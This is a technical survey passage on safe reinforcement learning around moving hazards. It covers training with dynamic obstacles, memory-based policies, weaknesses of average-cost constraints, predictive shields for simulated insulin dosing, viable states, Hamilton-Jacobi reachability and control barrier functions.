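The direct way to keep an agent from linking hazards to fixed places is to move the hazards during training episodes. Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, using rotating hazards that resemble lawn sprinklers. Each one sweeps a wedge-shaped forbidden area around its centre. The agent has to cross a field of them without touching a wedge, and it moves at a constant speed, so it cannot stop and wait. Training began without sprinklers and built up to between 9 and 12.

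The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the agent reached the goal. At constant speeds, it compares the agent with A*, a search algorithm that can calculate where each visible wedge will be. At random speeds, it compares the agent with UCT, which samples possible futures and has one second of computing time per decision.

| Sprinkler speed | What the agent can see | Learned policy | Search algorithm |
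|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Whole field | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Constant | Nearby area only | 81.3% | 96.4% |
| Random | Whole field | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Random | Nearby area only | 75.9% | 74.8% |

The agent learned something useful from training with moving hazards, and it needed less than 3 milliseconds per decision. But it still failed in about one run in seven, even when it could see the whole field and every sprinkler turned at the same constant speed. These failures include runs in which it left the field or ran out of time, so the collision rate was lower by an unknown amount.

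The policy had no memory but could anticipate motion from a single image. At constant speeds, all the sprinklers turned the same way at the same rate, so the policy could predict where they would go from their positions alone. At random speeds, Iceland and colleagues drew faster sprinklers in a brighter shade, which gave the policy information that a camera would not normally provide. They tested the policy only on the kinds of scenario it had trained on, so the results do not show how it would cope with, say, faster sprinklers.

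*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* (2026) gives a walking robot the obstacles' velocities as well as their positions. The robot succeeded in 98.0% of trials with stationary obstacles and 88.0% with moving ones. Removing either the positions or the velocities severely reduced its performance. This is only indirect evidence about avoidance, because robots missing either input mostly fell over or ran out of time instead of colliding.

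Policies not trained to avoid a particular hazard do much worse. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) tested a general-purpose robot-arm policy near an object that the arm was not supposed to touch. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving object, the arm disturbed the object in an average of 65.62% of episodes.

### Policies with memory

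When a single observation does not show how a hazard is moving, an agent can compare several observations. A policy with memory chooses each action from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, or from a summary of that history. This lets the agent adapt during use even though its network no longer changes, an ability called in-context reinforcement learning.

Moeini and colleagues apply the idea to hazards that the agent cannot see. In one experiment, a 9-by-9 grid contains 25 invisible obstacles, and the agent observes only its own position. It incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle, and it has to remember where that happened. Most obstacles were near the centre of the grid in training and near the edges in the test, yet the agent's test costs fell from one episode to the next as its record of the grid grew. So it had learned a way of finding hazards that worked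 outside the area where most of them had been during training.

This method has two drawbacks when hazards change. First, the agent discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, which breaks G ¬hazard and, with real lava, would end the run. Second, the obstacles stayed in place throughout each test. The agent remembers a list of places, so if the obstacles moved, it would avoid safe cells and enter dangerous ones. It would be repeating the original mistake with places it had memorised during use.

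An experiment without hazards suggests that this risk is serious. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained agents to repeatedly search a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. The layout stayed the same for all 500 steps of a training task. In one test it stayed the same for 4,000 steps, and in another it changed every 500 steps while the agent kept its memory. The table gives the average number of doors opened per 500 steps.

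| Type of memory | Same layout, last 500 steps | After a change of layout |
|---|---|---|
| New method: recent steps plus a summary that it regularly rewrites | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Full history | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Growing list of summaries (Memo) | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Recent steps only | 2.9 | 1.9 |

After the layout changed, the agents with the three older kinds of long-term memory did worse than the agent with almost none. Their memories had helped while the layout stayed the same, but probably hindered them afterward. The new method did much better but recovered in only about a third of layouts. It handled changes better in a second task, a maze whose map changed every 1,000 steps. There it reached 23.0 goals per 500 steps on the fourth map, compared with 26.6 at the end of a run on a single map.

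Wang and colleagues also replaced an agent's summary with one from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in the other room. The summary evidently stored locations, and the agent acted on them without first checking that they were still correct.

Run and Ding recommend that tests of such agents measure performance before a change, the drop immediately after it, the speed of recovery, and whether the agent can reuse old knowledge if earlier conditions return. The drop matters most for an avoidance rule. An agent can make up later for opening no doors in the 100 steps after a change, but if it enters a fire in that time, it has already broken the rule.

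### More agents and obstacles than in training

A different approach is to not require the agent to learn avoidance. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, combine a learned policy with a fixed controller for groups of simulated robots. The robots move during the episode, so each is a moving hazard to the others. Every eight time steps, the policy gives each robot a nearby point to head for. The controller computes the movement toward that point and corrects it at every step to prevent collisions.

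For robot *i* and a neighbour *j* at positions *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the controller enforces

(*r* + *δ*)² − ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ‖² ≤ 0, where *δ* = *d*₀ + *v*²/(2*a*)

The two must stay at least *r* + *δ* apart. The safety radius *r* and the margin *d*₀ are fixed, *v* is the speed at which the two are approaching each other, and *a* is how hard they can brake. The term *v*²/(2*a*) is the braking distance, so doubling the approach speed requires four times as much room for braking. To enforce the inequality, the controller adds a non-negative spare amount to its left side so that the total is zero. The combinations of positions, speeds and spare amounts that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller cancels any part of a movement that would leave the surface and allows the rest.

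Guo and colleagues trained the policy with three robots and three obstacles in two dimensions, or six obstacles in three dimensions. They tested it with up to 21 robots or obstacles in the same space. Nearly 100% of the robots still avoided every collision, whereas methods that learned avoidance through penalties or cost limits became much less safe as the number of robots grew.

The results below compare one two-dimensional task and one three-dimensional task at the training size, and show what keeps the robots safe. A robot counts as successful if it reaches its goal without ever being unsafe.

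| Version | 2D: safe | 2D: successful | 3D: safe | 3D: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the goal | 32.23% | 32.17% | 74.43% | 40.00% |
| With the fixed controller | 97.60% | 49.17% | 99.57% | 42.87% |
| With the controller and the learned policy | 99.83% | 87.29% | 99.80% | 93.67% |

The fixed controller provided almost all of the safety, and the learned policy mainly helped the robots reach their goals. The good results with 21 robots are therefore less surprising, because the controller calculates each distance from current positions and speeds and does not rely on memorised places. This makes the study poor evidence that learned avoidance works beyond the trained range, and the decline of the methods that did learn avoidance suggests that it does not.

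The controller also has limits that matter more in a crowd. It considers only the three nearest neighbours, and a robot moving in two dimensions can fully satisfy at most two constraints at once when both are at their limit. Guo and colleagues attribute violation rates of up to 2% to both restrictions, the length of the time steps, and errors in estimating neighbours' states. The braking distance between two robots also assumes that both brake, which is reasonable when every robot runs the same controller but not when the hazard is a spreading fire.

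## Why a limit on average cost can hide failures in rare episodes

A cost limit applies to the average over episodes, so if the hazard rarely moves, an agent can meet the limit in training and still fail every time the hazard does move.

### An average limit and two stronger requirements

For a constrained Markov decision process (one with costs and limits), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy *π* as

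*J*_C(*π*) = E[*C*₀ + *γC*₁ + *γ*²*C*₂ + …]

where *C*ₜ is the cost at step *t* and E is the average over episodes. The cost limit is the condition *J*_C(*π*) ≤ *d*.

Suppose each step in a hazard costs 1 and every other step costs 0. Discounting then gives late hazards very little weight. With *γ* = 0.99, a hazard at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total. An agent that entered a hazard at step 500 and stayed there for 500 steps would have a discounted cost of about 0.65. Ray and colleagues list the undiscounted total over an episode as a common alternative, which here equals the number of steps spent in a hazard.

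Even without discounting, the average limit is weaker than the avoidance rule. Two other requirements come closer to it.

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average | The expected number of steps in a hazard is at most *d* |
| Probabilistic | An episode satisfies G ¬hazard with probability at least 1 − *δ* |
| Every episode | An episode satisfies G ¬hazard with probability 1 |

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how the first two are related:

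P(the agent enters a hazard) ≤ E[number of steps in a hazard]

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the events are "in a hazard at step 1", "in a hazard at step 2" and so on, that sum is the expected number of steps in a hazard. The probability that an episode enters a hazard is therefore at most this expected number. Limiting it to 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes never enter a hazard. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

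Designers still have reasons to limit average cost. Wachi and colleagues note that average cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so existing algorithms need little modification, whereas the probabilistic requirement is hard to solve directly. Stricter requirements also usually reduce the reward the agent can earn.

### How training enforces the average

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into an adjustable price. They maximise

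*J*_R(*π*) − *λ*(*J*_C(*π*) − *d*)

where *J*_R is the expected return and *λ* ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates the average cost. It raises *λ* if the estimate is above *d* and lowers it, though never below zero, if the estimate is below *d*. PPO-Lagrangian combines this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. The price responds only after the cost has changed, so the cost can swing back and forth across the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods as prone to violations and oscillation.

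Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, recalculates the trade-off between return and cost at each update. It searches a small neighbourhood of the current policy (the trust region) for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is at most *d*. The estimates use only episodes run with the current policy. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, they match the true return and cost in value and slope at the current policy, which is why the search has to stay close to it.

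Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on the cost after an update:

*J*_C(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2*κ*) *γε* / (1 − *γ*)²

Here *κ* is the size of the trust region, and *ε* is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With *γ* = 0.99 and *κ* = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400*ε*, so the ceiling can be far above the limit. Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods.

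Both methods summarise safety in a single estimate, the average cost. Neither takes account of how that cost is spread over episodes.

### A hazard that moves in one episode out of a hundred

Hazra and colleagues tested several algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots have to reach goals without entering hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25. Suppose an agent in such a task never enters the hazard as long as it stays in its usual place. In one training episode in a hundred, the hazard moves at the start, and the agent stands in it for all 1,000 steps. The average cost is

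0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

which is well within the limit. If the hazard then moves in every episode of use, the average cost is 1,000, or 40 times the limit, although the policy has not changed. More generally, if the hazard moves in a share *p* of training episodes, the average is 1,000*p*. The agent can fail completely in all of those episodes and still meet the limit as long as *p* is at most 2.5%.

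Many different patterns of behaviour produce the same average.

| Behaviour in training | Average cost | Episodes that satisfy G ¬hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps in a hazard in every episode | 10 | 0% |
| 100 steps in a hazard in one episode in 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 steps in a hazard in one episode in 100 | 10 | 99% |

Ray and colleagues also recommend measuring the cost rate over the whole of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines this rate as the total cost divided by the number of steps. The rate is 0.01 for all three patterns, so it does not distinguish them either.

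The agent that fails whenever the hazard moves has the best record in the last column and even meets the probabilistic requirement with *δ* = 0.01. Replacing the average with a probability therefore does not reveal the problem, because both measures combine the few episodes in which the hazard moves with the many in which it stays still.

Training may also do nothing to correct the failure. While the average cost is 10, a Lagrangian method keeps lowering *λ*, and if more time in hazards would not earn the agent more reward, *λ* falls to zero. Cost then has no effect on training, so the agent has an incentive to learn to avoid the moving hazard only if doing so brings more reward. A fixed penalty would preserve a small incentive, proportional to *p*.

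An alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, called conditional value at risk. For the worst 1% of episodes in this example, that average is 1,000, so the agent clearly fails. But if the hazard moved in only one episode in 10,000, the worst 1% would again average 10. Wachi and colleagues describe another option, which is to limit the total cost of each episode. The agent starts with a budget of 25, which shrinks with each step in a hazard and must never fall below zero. If the agent's state includes the remaining budget, it can learn to be more careful as the budget runs low.

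A more direct remedy is to add a second cost function that counts steps in a hazard only after the hazard has moved. To keep the average at 25 in episodes where the hazard moves, the designer would set the second limit at 25*p*, or 0.25 when *p* is 0.01. This remedy requires a state that records whether the hazard has moved, a good estimate of *p*, and enough training episodes with a moving hazard to measure the cost.

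### Setting the limit to zero

When the limit is zero, the three requirements are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every episode that can occur in training has zero cost. To meet this limit, the agent in the example would have to learn to avoid the moving hazard.

This improvement is limited to the training conditions. If no fire ever broke out in the corridor during training, an agent that walked straight to the goal would have an average cost of zero, but it would still walk into the first fire it met.

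Rare events cause a similar difficulty even when training includes them, because the algorithm estimates cost from only a sample of episodes. If the hazard moves in one episode in a hundred, a batch of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no such episode. An agent that always fails when the hazard moves would have a measured cost of 0 in about four batches out of five and at least 50 in the rest. If the hazard moves in one episode in 10,000, the same agent has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without any cost.

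A limit of zero is also hard to train with. The measured cost can never be below the limit, so a Lagrangian method can only raise *λ* or leave it unchanged. Exploration keeps producing some cost, so *λ* may rise until the agent does nothing useful. CPO's ceiling still allows a cost above zero after each update. If a fire can break out where the agent is standing, no policy has an average cost of zero.

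### Insulin doses for patients outside training

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) shows how much less safe an agent can become outside its training conditions. The researchers trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients every five minutes, using eight algorithms that train under a cost limit, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The patients were children, adolescents or adults who had type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one.

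For each of these nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained each algorithm on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, with a cost limit of 100 per simulated day. They then tested the policies on nine other patients from the same age group, for seven simulated days at a time. They measured time in range (the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a risk index that accounts for both low and high readings. The table gives averages over three training runs.

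| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: unseen patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
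| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues use two safety targets, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both on the training patient, but none of them met either on unseen patients. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range fell by about 10 percentage points, which is roughly 2.4 more hours a day outside the safe range. PCPO had already failed in training, so its result is weak evidence about new patients.

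These are clinical measures, not the cost that training limited, so they do not show directly how far that cost rose. They are also averages over patients, and some patients may have done much worse. Each group had only one training patient, so the average cost during training contained no information about the other patients. A stricter cost limit might have given the policies more margin, but it would not have added that information.

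This experiment varied the patient's physiology rather than a region in space. The dangerous glucose levels were the same for everyone, but the same dose or meal affected each patient differently. In the Markov decision process, the transition function changed while the hazard labels stayed the same. The change also came between episodes, so the study is only indirect evidence about hazards that move during an episode.

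Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety with a shield that predicts glucose over the next two hours, using a model that adapts to each patient's recent measurements. The shield tests the policy's most likely insulin doses with every available meal size and makes an action less likely if the predicted glucose goes too low or too high. The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added.

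| Patients | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | +8.05 | +4.70 |
| Type 2, with pump | +14.15 | +13.54 |
| Type 2, without pump | +4.46 | +5.17 |

The gains of 13 to 14% that Kwon and colleagues highlight apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. Across the three groups, the average gain is 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO. Their respective losses on unseen patients are 10.1 and 10.6 points.

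Prediction mattered because insulin takes time to act. A simpler shield followed fixed rules based on the patient's current glucose, its trend and the insulin still active. Among type 1 patients treated with PPO-Lagrangian, this shield reduced low-glucose events from 13.33% to 3.47%. But it increased high-glucose events from 1.99% to 14.17%, and time in range fell.

The predictive shield also has drawbacks. With PPO-Lagrangian, it intervened in 28% of decisions and increased the evaluation's computing time about 41-fold, although the five minutes between decisions leave enough time for this. It could not correct PCPO's failures, because it mainly chooses among the policy's own candidate actions. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate its forecasts. Of the changes they discuss, these most resemble a hazard that moves during an episode.

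The shield's guarantee is conditional. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, the model does not overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any time in the next two hours. If the shield permits only actions with a predicted minimum of at least 80 mg/dL, actual glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL for those two hours with at least the same probability. This guarantee covers one decision at a time. A seven-day test contains 2,016 decisions, so the guarantee does not establish how likely a whole episode is to avoid low glucose.

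### A guaranteed probability in every episode

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) describes a method that guarantees a chosen probability of satisfying a rule in each whole episode, including the first episode of training. The designer does not need exact transition probabilities, but must know, for every action in every state, which next states are possible and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − *ε*.

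The method applies to tasks with deadlines, such as collecting a package and delivering it in time. Let *D* be the number of steps needed to finish the task if every move goes as intended. A successful move reduces *D* by one, and Aksaray and colleagues assume that a failed move increases it by at most one. With *k* steps left, the agent can therefore afford *m* failed moves, where *m* is (*k* − *D*)/2 rounded down. If it heads straight for completion, its probability of finishing in time is at least

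Σ_{*i*=0}^{*m*} [*k*! / (*i*! (*k* − *i*)!)] *ε*^*i* (1 − *ε*)^(*k*−*i*)

For example, let *ε* be 0.1 and the required probability 0.7. If an agent is four steps from finishing and has six steps left, it can fail one move and still finish in time, and the formula gives 0.89. With only five steps left, every move must succeed, and the formula gives 0.59. Before training begins, the method removes every action that could lead to a situation where the formula gives less than 0.7. The agent then learns from the actions that remain. If none remain, it takes the most direct route to finishing the task.

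Aksaray and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery drone on an 8-by-8 grid, where each move had the intended result 90% of the time. The drone completed its deliveries as required in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes, above the required 70%. A standard learning algorithm rewarded only for completing the task succeeded in 35.8%, because it had no protection while it was learning.

The formula does not carry over directly to an avoidance rule. A drone that drifts off course can make up the lost steps, but once an agent has entered a hazard, no later move can make the episode satisfy G ¬hazard. Aksaray and colleagues note that designers can enforce some safety rules by removing unsafe states from the model before training. If the hazard moves, the state must include the hazard's position, and the list of possible next states must cover every way the hazard could move. If the list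 omits a possible movement, the model could retain actions that lead into the hazard, and any probability calculated from the model could be wrong from the first episode.

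## States that are free of hazard but can no longer escape

An agent can have obeyed G ¬hazard at every step so far and still have no way to keep obeying it. A viable state is one from which some sequence of actions avoids every present and future hazard. If no sequence does, the agent is in an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines this for vehicles as a state from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. The definition includes states that are already forbidden, but the troublesome ones are those that still have no hazard label.

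Viability depends on how the hazard moves and which actions the agent has, not on the agent's policy. Even a perfect policy fails from an inevitable collision state, so failing from one is not evidence of poor learning. In Iceland and colleagues' test with constant sprinkler speeds, however, a search algorithm that saw the whole field never failed, so inescapable starting positions do not explain the learned policy's failures.

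### Braking toward a wall

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall with speed *v*, and its brakes can take off at most *u* metres per second every second. Full braking stops the car after *v*/*u* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*u*) before it stops. If the car can only brake, a state at distance *p* from the wall is viable exactly when

*p* ≥ *v*²/(2*u*)

With *u* = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. If it is 20 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, it has not hit anything, but it will hit the wall at about 14 m/s even with full braking. If it is moving at 10 m/s from the same position, it can stop with 10 m to spare. A labelling function based only on position gives both states the same label.

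Derajić uses this example to distinguish the set of all states that satisfy the constraint now from the maximal safe set, which contains only the states from which the robot can satisfy it forever. Limits on acceleration make the maximal safe set smaller, and they complicate avoidance even when the robot has a good plan. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* that a robot can pick a velocity that would clear an obstacle and still collide while changing to it.

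### The corridor solved backward

In the corridor, the agent has no momentum and can reverse at once. It can still get trapped, because the fire moves two cells per step and the agent moves one.

We can find the viable cells by working backward from the end. From time 9 onward, only cell 0 is free, so only cell 0 is viable. At time 8, cells 0 and 1 are free, and an agent in either can be in cell 0 at time 9, so both are viable. At time 7, cells 0 to 3 are free. An agent in cell 2 can reach cell 1 by time 8, but an agent in cell 3 can get only as far as cell 2, which burns at time 8, so cell 3 is free but not viable.

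| Time | Free cells | Viable cells | Free but not viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 7 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 7 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | none |
| 9 and later | 0 | 0 | none |

An agent that walks straight toward the goal is in cell 5 at time 5, when the fire appears three cells away. If it retreats at once, it is in cell 4 at time 6 and cell 3 at time 7, both still free of fire. At time 8 it is in cell 2, where the fire reaches it. No other choice would have kept it safe for longer.

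The fatal move was the step from cell 4 to cell 5. The agent chose it at time 4, when nothing in the corridor was burning. Had it stayed in cell 4 for one step, it could still have retreated in time. A rule that reacts to the current fire, however quickly, comes one step too late. The agent can make the right choice at time 4 only because the fire keeps to a timetable that it can learn. (If the starting time is unknown, the agent needs a different rule, which a later section works out.)

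Predicting where the fire will be is not enough to identify the viable cells. The predicted labels described earlier mark a cell as a hazard if it will burn within the next *k* steps. At time 5, labels with *k* = 1 leave cells 0 to 5 unmarked, even though the agent can no longer escape from cell 5. Labels with *k* = 2 leave only cells 0 to 3 unmarked and exclude cell 4, from which the agent can still escape. No value of *k* identifies the viable cells at time 5, because the labels depend only on when each cell will burn, not on whether the agent can leave in time.

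The same backward reasoning helps assign blame after an accident. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) computes, for each moment in a log of real traffic, whether the car still had an evasive trajectory, given the paths that surrounding vehicles went on to take. The method assumes that those vehicles would not have reacted to the car within the short period it examines. If the recording ends too early, it extends their paths at their last speed and heading. If no evasive trajectory exists, the collision was already unavoidable, to the extent that these assumptions hold. An evasive trajectory is weaker evidence that the collision was still avoidable, because a car that can stay clear for a few seconds may still be heading into a trap. In a log of the corridor run, this test would find the last escape at time 4, four steps before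 the retreating agent burned.

### Relative speed

If the front advances one cell per step instead of two, every free cell is viable. The front still starts in cell 8 at time 5, but it covers cells 7 and 8 at time 6 and reaches cell 1 only at time 12. Even an agent in cell 7 at time 5, next to the fire, can stay one cell ahead all the way to cell 0. An agent can therefore wait until the neighbouring cell catches fire before retreating.

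More generally, suppose the front is in cell *f* and advances *s* cells per step, where *s* is at least 1. A free cell *c* other than cell 0 is viable when

*c* < 1 + (*f* − 1)/*s*

With the front in cell 8, this gives cells 1 to 7 for *s* = 1 and cells 1 to 4 for *s* = 2. At three cells per step only cells 1 to 3 remain viable, and at four only cells 1 and 2. (Cell 0 is always viable.)

When a hazard is no faster than the agent and the way back is open, the agent needs little more than the current hazard label. When the hazard is faster, the agent can no longer escape from some states that are still free of hazard, and the number of these states grows with the hazard's speed. This may partly explain why the navigation policy trained without moving obstacles hit more pedestrians when they walked faster.

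Besides speed, the agent needs a place the fire cannot reach. If the fire could enter cell 0, the whole corridor would burn by time 9, and the agent would not be in a viable state even at time 0.

### Safe sets indexed by time

The method that worked in the corridor applies to any hazard whose movement the designer can predict. Let *S*ₜ be the set of viable states at time *t*. A state *x* belongs to *S*ₜ if

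1. *x* is not in the hazard region at time *t*, and
2. some action leads from *x* into *S*ₜ₊₁.

If an action can have several results, all of them must be in *S*ₜ₊₁. An agent that starts in *S*₀ and always picks an action that leads into the next set never enters a hazard, because each set contains only free states and every state in it has such an action.

The calculation has to start from some final set. This set was easy to choose in the corridor because the fire stops changing at time 9. If the hazard keeps moving, the designer has to cut the calculation off at some time *T*, and the result guarantees safety only until *T*. Suppose the designer had stopped at *T* = 7 in the corridor and counted every cell free at that time as safe. Those are cells 0 to 3, and working backward from them would give cells 0 to 5 at time 5. Cell 5 would then be counted as safe, even though an agent there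 can no longer escape the fire.

In *Computation of Avoidance Regions for Driver Assistance Systems*, Xausa, Baier and colleagues (2019) handle the end of the calculation by requiring the car to finish its manoeuvre in a target area, in a secure position and pointing roughly along the road. They compute the states from which a car can reach this area without leaving the road or hitting an obstacle. For moving obstacles, they use a separate set of permitted states for each moment. They then add time as a state variable that increases at a constant rate, which combines these sets into a single fixed set in a larger space. The corridor model likewise described a state by both cell and time.

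Adding time to the state takes much more memory and computation. Xausa and colleagues describe the car by four variables, which are its two position coordinates, its heading and its speed. With 100 grid points for each variable, a table of all states has 100 million entries, and adding time at the same resolution makes it 10 billion. They do not primarily intend the method for real-time use, and suggest that a car might interpolate between stored solutions for different scenarios.

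A car that is clear of an obstacle at two successive time steps may have clipped it in between, a possibility that the corridor example leaves out by convention. Xausa and colleagues therefore derive conditions that the computer checks only at discrete times but that guarantee that the car avoids the obstacle over the whole interval.

### A number instead of a yes or no

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates how safe a state is as well as whether it is safe. It starts from a constraint function *c*(*x*, *t*), which is negative when state *x* is in the hazard region at time *t* and otherwise measures the margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from then on if it acts as well as possible:

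*V*(*x*, *t*) = max over actions of [ min over *τ* from *t* to *T* of *c*(*x*(*τ*), *τ*) ]

A state is viable up to time *T* if its value is at least zero. For the car and the wall, *c* is the distance *p*, and the state's value while the car approaches the wall is *p* − *v*²/(2*u*). At 20 m and 20 m/s the value is −20, because to stop, the car would need 20 m more than it has.

In the corridor, let the margin be the number of free cells between the agent and the front, or a negative number if the agent is burning. The table follows two agents that start to retreat at time 5.

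| Time | Front | From cell 4: position | Margin | From cell 5: position | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At time 5, cell 4 has a margin of 3 and a value of 0, while cell 5 has a margin of 2 and a value of −1. The margins differ by only 1, but the agent in cell 4 survives and the agent in cell 5 does not.

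A computer finds these values backward, one step at a time:

*V*ₜ(*x*) = min{ *c*ₜ(*x*), max over actions of *V*ₜ₊₁(next state) }

In other words, the worst moment is either now or later, and if it is later, the agent picks the action that makes it least bad. In continuous time, this rule becomes the equation

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *u* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*), *c*(*x*, *t*) − *V*(*x*, *t*) } = 0

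with *V*(*x*, *T*) = *c*(*x*, *T*) at the end. Here *f*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which the state changes under action *u*, and ∇*V* is the gradient of *V* with respect to the state. If the second term is zero, the worst moment is now. If the first is zero, the worst moment is still to come, and the best action keeps the value constant until then.

When a hazard's movement is uncertain, the designer can treat the hazard as an opponent. The agent chooses actions to maximise the smallest margin, and the hazard moves within stated limits to minimise it. Derajić lets the opponent react to the robot's actions but not anticipate them. A state that remains safe against this opponent is also safe against any movement within the same limits that depends on less information.

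The equation is hard to solve for detailed robot models. Derajić puts the practical limit for grid methods at about five or six state variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. Each solution applies only to the hazard it was computed for, so a robot that discovers new obstacles would in principle have to solve the equation again after every observation. If the obstacles keep changing, there may be no fixed solution to precompute.

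### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives the agent a condition to check at each moment, without solving for its whole future. It is a function *h*(*x*, *t*) that is zero or positive in the states the designer wants to keep the agent in. For a moving hazard, the agent's action must satisfy

∂*h*/∂*t* + ∇*h* · *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γh*

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. The agent's motion contributes ∇*h* · *f*(*x*, *u*), and the hazard contributes ∂*h*/∂*t*. The constant *γ* > 0 determines how quickly *h* is allowed to fall. The allowed rate is high far from the boundary, where *h* is large, and shrinks to zero at the boundary, where *h* is zero.

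The effect of ∂*h*/∂*t* is easiest to see in a continuous corridor. The agent moves at velocity *u*, at most 1 m/s in either direction, with positive values toward the fire. The fire moves toward the agent at 0.5 m/s. Let *h* be the gap between them in metres and *γ* be 1 per second. Then ∂*h*/∂*t* is −0.5, the agent's own movement contributes −*u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ *h* − 0.5. Leaving out the hazard's term gives *u* ≤ *h*.

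| Gap | Highest permitted velocity | Without the ∂*h*/∂*t* term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s toward the fire | 1 m/s toward the fire |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s toward the fire | 1 m/s toward the fire |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.5 m/s toward the fire |
| 0 | 0.5 m/s away from the fire | 0 |

The term requires an agent at a gap of zero to retreat as fast as the fire advances. Without it, the agent may stand still while the fire moves over it. The term is zero for a stationary hazard, so a designer who tests only with stationary hazards would not notice that it was missing.

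The condition works only if the agent always has an action that satisfies it. Suppose the fire moves at 2 m/s. The condition is now *u* ≤ *h* − 2, and once the gap is less than 1 m, even full retreat is too slow. The gap is then no longer a valid barrier function. A better one measures time to spare. If the fire is *f* metres from the refuge and the agent is *p* metres from it, the fire needs *f*/2 seconds to get there and the agent needs *p*, so

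*h* = *f*/2 − *p*

∂*h*/∂*t* is −1, and when the agent has no time to spare, running at full speed keeps *h* at zero until it reaches the refuge. With distances counted in cells, the formula gives 0 for cell 4 and −1 for cell 5 at time 5, which match their Hamilton-Jacobi values. Derajić explains that this kind of match is general. Wherever the exact value function has a gradient, some permitted action keeps it from falling, so the function is a natural candidate for a barrier function. But it can have kinks, where the usual proofs do not apply.

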